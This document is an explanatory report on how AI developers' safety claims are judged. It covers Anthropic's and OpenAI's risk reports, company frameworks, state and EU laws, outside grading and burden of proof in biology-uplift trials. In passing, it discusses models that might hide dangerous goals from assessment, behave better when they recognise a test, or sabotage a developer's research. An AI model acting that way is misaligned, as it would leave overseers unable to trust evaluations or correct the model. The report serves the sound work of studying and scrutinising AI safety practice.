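# How AI developers' safety claims are judged, and how competition affects the standard

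## What a safety claim says and who decides whether to accept it

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer that the risk from a model, or from a way of using it, is acceptably low. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, make such claims when they release a model, and sometimes about models that only their own staff use. Usually, the developer has run the tests and its managers have judged the results before anyone outside the company sees the claim.

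In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), for example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI models automating research and development (R&D) was "very low", because its models were not capable enough. To judge this claim, a reader has to know which model, harm and uses it covers, how much risk "very low" means, and how long the claim is meant to hold.

### One claim, taken apart

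The claim covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and the company's weaker models. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an outside review of the claim, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR warns in a footnote that the claim does not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

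The claim covers only catastrophic harm, a term Anthropic reserves for the most severe outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A fraud that someone commits with the model's help falls outside the claim, however costly. Anthropic describes three ways automated research could lead to catastrophe. A state could gain a sudden lead in weapons or surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could do the research themselves and use the results. AI that improves AI could also speed up progress so much that many other dangers arrive at once.

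Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 lacks the ability to automate research, so it attaches no condition about use and does not discuss, in that part of its report, who uses the model or under what controls. If the argument is right, the model cannot automate research for a customer or for an Anthropic engineer.

The "very low" risk rating has no number attached. A reader can compare it with other ratings in the same report, where Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. But the reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Whether a risk is low enough depends on an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk or doubt is tolerable. Anthropic believed that, with risks at these levels, its work as a whole passed "a societal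 cost-benefit test".

The claim has no expiry date either. Anthropic considered the risk low "for the time being" and promised a new report every three to six months. The next one came on 14 August 2026. According to a security writer's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic now rated the risk from automated R&D "low" but was less confident in that rating, because models scored so near the top of its best task-based tests that the tests no longer registered improvement. Anthropic also saw signs that models were getting faster at automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Within six months, the February claim about Claude Opus 4.6 no longer covered the models people were worried about, though none of this proves the claim wrong.

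Saturation was already a problem in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of one internal set of AI research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher only if the score had been below 0.6. The company therefore relied on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether, within three months and with better supporting software, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

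### Four kinds of safety claim

The February claim is an inability claim, meaning it rests on the model being unable to do the harmful thing. A developer can also argue that safeguards stop the harm, that the model is not disposed to cause it, or that the model adds little to a risk that already exists, and each of these four arguments needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
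|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot automate the work of a research team | Tests that draw out the model's full ability, with a margin for better tools later |
| The safeguards stop it | Claude Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology, but filters block help with weapons | Determined attacks on the safeguards, and records showing that they run wherever the model does |
| The model is not disposed to do it | Claude Opus 4.6 has no hidden goal that would lead it to sabotage Anthropic's work | Behaviour in tests and in real use, and grounds for thinking the model cannot fake it |
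| It adds little to existing risk | A new model gives an attacker nothing that a rival's public model does not | A comparison with the other models and their safeguards, and an estimate of the total risk |

The main worry with an inability claim is that testing may not reveal everything the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. In April 2025, the company wrote in the same document that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems for which it could no longer rely on such limitations.

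At that point a developer has to base its argument on safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filtering, access limits or security for the model's files. OpenAI says it might use evidence including attacks by experts, public rewards for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), counts of jailbreaks in real use, and the time it takes to fix a new one.

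All of these measure how strong a safeguard is, but even a strong safeguard can be switched off. Anthropic's February claim about known biological weapons relied in part on classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters had not covered some contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. When it disclosed the gap in August, it also revised its earlier rating for the worse, according to ai.rud.is. Even a skilled attack on the filters would not reveal a gap like that, so someone has to check where they are running.

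Claims about disposition are harder to establish. Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 would not sabotage the company's work has three main parts. The first is that very similar earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use. The second is that an assessment combining simulated scenarios, inspection of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use found no dangerous goals. The third is that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. This last part is an inability claim, so the whole argument gets weaker as models improve. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier version of the argument in March. It agreed that the risk was very low but doubted how sensitive the assessment was, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

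The last row of the table concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. This measure is flawed when used alone, because ten developers could each truthfully say that their model adds little to the risk from the other nine, while the ten together pose a serious danger. Anthropic therefore also estimates what it calls absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like its own. For automated research, it claimed that both risks were "very low". To make a marginal claim, a developer also has to know how capable its rivals' models are and how well they are protected, most of which it can judge only from outside.

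### Where claims appear

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. Eight give conditions for halting development. A framework sets rules, but readers can't learn from it whether a given model meets them.

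Readers can look for that in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares system cards and similar release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The better ones let an outsider follow the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, then to a safeguard and the risk that remains. The weaker ones give a polished conclusion but leave out the decision rule behind it, the test conditions, or the exact version tested. The version can matter a good deal. OpenAI's system card for o1 warned that the company had tested a near-final version and that the released one might perform differently.

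Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are separate from its system cards, assess the overall risk from the company's models, including some that it runs only internally. They consider safeguards as well as abilities. Anthropic omits some passages from the public version for reasons such as law, trade secrets or public safety. The public version can also be out of date when published, since its coverage may stop up to 30 days earlier. It covers only the dangers that Anthropic has chosen to prioritize. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it odd that cyberattacks were still not among them in August 2026.

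A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument covers only that use, so it may not hold if the developer gives the model new tools or a new group of users. Samadi observes that system cards often serve as safety cases without being called that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

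### Who accepts or rejects a claim

Inside the company, safety staff run the tests and write up the results, and the chief executive and the board can act on them. Outsiders cannot always tell who the safety staff are. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, the group that assessed its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

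In an external review, people from outside the company assess a claim and may see unpublished material, as METR did for the February report. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for them to assess its work from inside the company, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Regulators also constrain developers, though in California they do so largely through the companies' own documents. The state's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they themselves use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks also served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

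Customers accept a claim by using the model. Anthropic expected the users of Claude Opus 4.6 to include the general public, major governments and rival developers. Most customers cannot run tests like those above, and a catastrophe would also harm people who aren't customers. Other researchers can run tests, and their evidence can be decisive, but many have to wait until the model is public. METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion largely because of its own measurements and because of evidence that could not have existed at release: after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

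### The chain of decision at Anthropic and OpenAI

The February claim came out under version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets out the route for a claim of this kind. The company's own experts assess the risk and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. (For the February report there was an internal review of this sort, which Anthropic later showed to METR.)

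The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. After approving it, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

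So the board and the trust normally receive notice of a decision. The policy requires their explicit approval only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review. thezvi notes that the trust had not done so for the August report.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group receives a report on what a model can do and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Management also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which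 OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November the company said a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. It described the advisory group's role loosely, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

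At both companies, management usually makes the final decision, and the company earns money when the model goes on sale. The company also sets the threshold (Anthropic revised the one for automated research in April 2026 and again in July), chooses the tests and scores them, so anyone asked to rely on the result has to decide how much to trust a developer's assessment of its own model. A company can still decide against a release, and OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But Anthropic writes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

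## Who writes the standard and what happens when it is broken

So far, no third party routinely writes the standards for judging AI developers' safety claims. Anyone who wants to test a claim has to start from the standard that the developer wrote for itself.

### Finding the standard that applies

The first thing to check about a claim is its date, because developers often revise their frameworks. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its web page lists the versions since 2023, some with a marked-up copy showing the changes. The page lists none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite, where a reader would need one most. Google DeepMind's similar page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four versions since May 2024.

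A small revision can decide whether a claim holds. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. A July revision excludes the case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace level. A claim Anthropic made in June falls under the earlier wording, so a reader who checked it against the current policy would be applying a slightly different test.

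The next step is to find the entry for the relevant danger and check whether it contains a promise. Anthropic's main table has one column for what the company plans to do and another for what it recommends to the whole industry. A reader who quotes the second column as Anthropic's own plan will hold the company to something it never promised. In other frameworks, whether a statement is a promise may depend on whether it uses "will" or "may".

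Developers also differ on how large a harm must be for their standard to cover it. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives no figure. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. (The definition is in a footnote to xAI's (2025) framework.) A chemical attack that killed 200 people with a model's help could therefore meet the law's definition but not OpenAI's.

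A company may also have a second framework, which it wrote for regulators, and the two can set different rules for the same model.

### The companies' own tests

The table compares frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. The table includes two successive xAI frameworks. The older one contained numerical limits, which xAI (2026) removed in June.

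| Framework | Operative words | Who decides | Can an outsider's reading fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No. An outsider can find the argument weak, but that does not bind Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | No, apart from a rule to halt development at the highest level |
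| Google, April 2026 | Remaining risk must be at "an acceptable level", with a safety case for the most dangerous abilities | "The appropriate governance function" | No |
| xAI, December 2025 | A dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2"; an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20" on restricted queries | The score | Yes for dishonesty, which a public test measures. No for restricted queries, because the questions are internal |
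| xAI, June 2026 | "An overall judgment based on all the available evidence" | xAI | No |

Anthropic keeps its wording open because it found lists of required controls too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The bigger limitation is that "strong argument" appears in the column of industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic commits to meeting that standard itself only in certain scenarios that depend on its rivals.

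Whatever rivals do, Anthropic promises to maintain its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, to publish Risk Reports on schedule, and to explain in them whether the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders can check whether the reports come out on schedule. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance, but the review covers procedure, not substance. The policy does not require Anthropic to change a decision when an outsider finds its evidence inadequate, as METR did with the February report.

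OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number either. It does describe its capability thresholds in some detail, and one rule attached to them leaves less room for judgment. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An outsider can ask to see that standard, although OpenAI still decides whether the model has reached the level. The rule came much closer to applying in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

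Google's reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can already do, and how often people have misused similar ones. For the most dangerous abilities, they also read a safety case and decide whether it is good enough. Google does not say who these reviewers are or how much risk is acceptable, and it admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, credits the April version with improvements but finds its governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited.

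xAI's old limit on dishonesty was the only test of the five that an outsider could have run in full. It used MASK, a public benchmark that asks a model a question neutrally, then puts it under pressure to lie, and compares the answers. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a further objection: MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk that a model with bad goals causes a catastrophe. That seems right, since a model could be honest under this kind of pressure and still be dangerous, or the reverse.

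Even a flawed numerical limit was useful, because when xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, outsiders could see that it did not meet the limit, and xAI had to argue that the limit did not apply. Nobody can make that comparison under the June 2026 framework. xAI writes that it reviews "risk tiers" for each category of risk, but its section on accepting risk sets out no tiers. Critics could have pressed xAI to replace its poor test with a better one, but an "overall judgment" is much harder for them to challenge.

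### What the laws add

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models, according to TensorFeed, a technology news site. The law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but each company decides what probability of such harm is acceptable, which model abilities to treat as warning signs and what protections to require.

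The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's violation of its own framework. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. To prove that a company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, for example, the state would have to show that the company was wrong about what was sufficient, even though the framework lets the company decide that.

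The fine is also small. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, compared it with Anthropic's reported revenue, then approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million fine is about half an hour's revenue. Gallagher listed several apparent breaches of company frameworks in the spring of 2026 and concluded that "no one is making them" follow the rules.

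New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also announced a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

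In the European Union, developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a public authority at least receives them and can ask questions.

The Code also goes further than California on acceptance criteria. A signatory has to say in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of ability. It has to leave a safety margin and consider the overall risk as well as each risk separately. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. However, the Code does not supply the tiers, and a company may publish little about them, as xAI did in its June framework, which borrows the Code's vocabulary throughout.

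Europe's maximum fines are much larger than California's. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As passed in 2024, it gave the European Commission this power from 2 August 2026. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Developers would have good reason to avoid a fine of that size, but the Commission would face the same difficulty as California, because it would first have to show that a company had misjudged a level of risk that the company itself had set.

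### The federal order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took a model off the market without using any of these laws. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 under export controls, citing national security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June. The order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

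That same month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's analysis treats the framework as a licensing system in practice, since a company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's product will hesitate to opt out.

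Here the government sets the acceptable level of risk and checks whether developers meet it. The penalty is losing the product, which is far more serious for a developer than a fine of $1 million. But outsiders cannot read the standard. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, a developer cannot know in advance what argument would satisfy the government, and a customer cannot tell what it means for a model to pass.

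### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have each split their standard in two. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner, because Anthropic defines risk tiers in it but attaches no binding protections to them.

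Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it cares about most, and that it will use separate documents where the law requires more or something different. Using separate documents is reasonable, because Anthropic and California define a catastrophe so differently that a single document would have to keep switching between two definitions. But Anthropic does not explain why the legal document should be the vaguer one.

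OpenAI took the same step on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it prepares under the EU Code. OpenAI's reasons resemble Anthropic's. It wants its voluntary framework to evolve with the science, use its own definitions, and not depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

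The legal document is thinner than the Preparedness Framework in some places but goes further in others. In it, OpenAI covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not among the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI also adopts California's lower threshold for harm, and undertakes to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Such a record would be useful for any safety claim, since developers seldom state how long their claims remain valid.

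OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its legal document describe the highest level of hacking ability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. The legal document calls the level Tier 3 and gives a description and some examples. Its general rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI kept developing a model at that level without a Critical standard, it would break its voluntary rule, but it is much less clear whether it would also break California law.

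Gallagher concludes that Anthropic treated the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments. That may be too harsh on Anthropic's motives, but the law does give companies a reason to promise less. California lawmakers chose to penalise companies for breaking their own promises, so a company's lawyers will omit any promise it might break from the document it can be fined for violating. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they think accountability requires that exposure.

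Cautious wording also spreads between developers. xAI's June 2026 framework explains how the company weighs remaining risk, and the sentences almost exactly match those in OpenAI's legal document, published a month earlier.

### How outside graders score the frameworks

Two nonprofits have graded the frameworks, and both gave low marks. In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Companies received lower scores for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team published its reasons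 for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores sound worse than they are, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark that other industries took decades to reach. Comparing the companies with each other may be more useful. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so much of what a typical company lacks is something at least one competitor has already promised to do.

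The results also support the impression given by the operative words. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, makes a broader assessment. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including their safety tests, protection of whistleblowers and military work. Five of the nine also answered its survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the five developers that appear in both assessments.

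| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The institute's framework grades agree fairly well with SaferAI's, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence. Only the grading was separate. Small gaps between companies also mean little, since the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI could easily result from how one researcher read one sentence. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

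Both assessments are now dated. Stelling and colleagues gave a score of 34% to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI's new framework came into force.

SaferAI's researchers graded only what companies had written. They checked whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn marks for having a threshold even if it was set too high ever to be reached. A company that publishes good promises and ignores them will therefore score better than a careful company that publishes little. The Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct, but it has to take official company reports as truthful. Its panel members could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot trace a grade back to its reasons as they can with SaferAI's.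 One of its indicators also records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with a policy, whatever its safety practices are.

The comments are probably more useful than the grades for judging a particular claim. In its recommendation to Google DeepMind, for example, the institute notes that it is unclear which internal body could stop a release independently of the company's executives. This is worth asking Google about any model.

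### Who should write the standard

Gallagher would have someone other than the companies write the safety standard, and points to accounting as a model. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the rules for company accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees it. Auditors check each company against rules that the company did not write. Gallagher considers a separate rule-writer essential because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own compliance framework would probably pass it, and the pass would mean very little.

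Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) have proposed a different arrangement, which Gallagher also describes. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and private regulators that it licenses and supervises would compete to develop methods of achieving them. These methods could change quickly without new legislation. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme would depend on a government able to recognise lax regulators and willing to revoke their licences.

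According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball makes the opposing argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. On this view, it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it does not prescribe what a framework must contain.

An accounting board for AI would have to write rules for measurements that experts do not yet know how to make. Anthropic, which has some of the best-informed people in the field, revised its threshold for automated research twice in four months, remarking that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a legislature had written the first version into law, it would now be enforcing a definition that Anthropic had given up. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most existing standards for managing AI risk date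 from before general-purpose models, and that no stable scientific consensus has replaced them.

But Ball's argument applies mainly to tests, thresholds and technical safeguards. It is much weaker against rules that a company must name the person who can stop a release, maintain an internal audit, or publicly justify any weakening of its commitments, because these don't depend on the state of the technology. The scores from Stelling and colleagues are consistent with this distinction. The best practice found anywhere in the industry scores 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented. A legislature could require governance measures now and leave risk analysis to a body that can revise its rules every few months.

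Technologists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone cause a disaster, but they have no special authority to say how much of that risk everyone else should tolerate. At present, the companies either choose the tolerable level privately or avoid stating one. Anthropic itself would like governments to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

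In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and according to Gallagher it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. If Congress agreed, American developers would keep writing their own standards, and outside Europe they would have no legal duty to follow them.

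## How much evidence is enough, and who carries the burden of proof

Anyone who judges a safety claim can err by accepting a false claim, which lets a dangerous model go on sale, or by rejecting a true one, which deprives people of a harmless model's benefits. Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely. But once the evidence is in, a judge can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other.

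When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether to risk releasing a dangerous product or delaying a safe one. Most software is treated as "safe until shown dangerous", so its release goes ahead unless critics produce evidence of harm. Regulators treat new medicines as "dangerous until shown safe", so release waits until the developer produces evidence of safety.

Suppose a reviewer will tolerate a 1% chance of disaster, and experts who have read all the test results put the chance somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. A rule that allows release unless someone shows the risk is above 1% would permit it, while a rule that requires evidence that the risk is below 1% would forbid it. With strong evidence, both rules would usually give the same result. But the evidence about the most capable AI models is often this imprecise, so the decision depends on the choice of rule in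 most cases.

### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, the company trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and defended its files against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added classifiers to block such help and more than 100 security controls against skilled criminals and other non-state attackers.

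Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic explained that a model needed ASL-3 protections unless the company had determined that it was far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below, but the company expected that later models might not be and started preparing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated the protections and said it did not know whether the model needed them.

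In one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, against 25% for those who had only the internet. That is 2.53 times as high, close to Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 but below it. However, the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so the ratio could have been anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, even before allowing for error in the 25%. Every participant also made mistakes serious enough to ruin the plan.

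Nine months later the question was still open. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of that version, calls this the grey zone. A model enters it when its developer can no longer show that the risk is low, and stays there until someone can show that the risk is high or finds new evidence that it is low.

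If the burden of proof had been reversed, Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 and its successors without the stronger filters for that whole period. The filters also had fairly minor drawbacks. They used some extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and Anthropic later described the cost to the company as reasonable. A developer can accept the burden of proof more easily if failing to meet it means adding a filter rather than giving up a product. Anthropic's older policy had also implied that the company would pause development if it could not meet the requirements for still more capable models, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

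The precaution also weakened Anthropic's incentive to test its more capable models. The company now gives ASL-3 protections to any model about as capable as Claude Opus 4, and it reserves its expensive human trials for weaker models, to learn whether lighter protections are enough. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means that the February 2026 report used trial results from Claude Opus 4 to describe Claude Opus 4.6, and that the company had little need to find out how much more dangerous the newer model was.

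In June 2026, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to make such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article. Later that year, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon. If that is right, the grey zone for known weapons lasted more than a year, and the precaution was justified by the end of it. A second grey zone may be opening for new weapons. Anthropic (2026) still concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to design one, but found the possibility much harder to rule out than before.

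### The trial that was meant to settle it

Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, hoping for a clearer answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

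People with AI did no better than people without it on the main measure, which was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

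Other results in the same trial favoured AI. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

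The trial found no significant effect on the main measure, but it did not exclude a doubling. Readers who presume safety will notice the first finding, those who presume danger will notice the second, and both are reading the trial correctly. The trial still narrowed the disagreement, since a typical effect much above 2.6 now looks unlikely for models of that generation. METR (2026) reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

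Results differ for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The obvious explanation for the difference between the two studies is that models teach knowledge better than manual skill. If so, the risk depends largely on how much a lack of manual skill holds attackers back.

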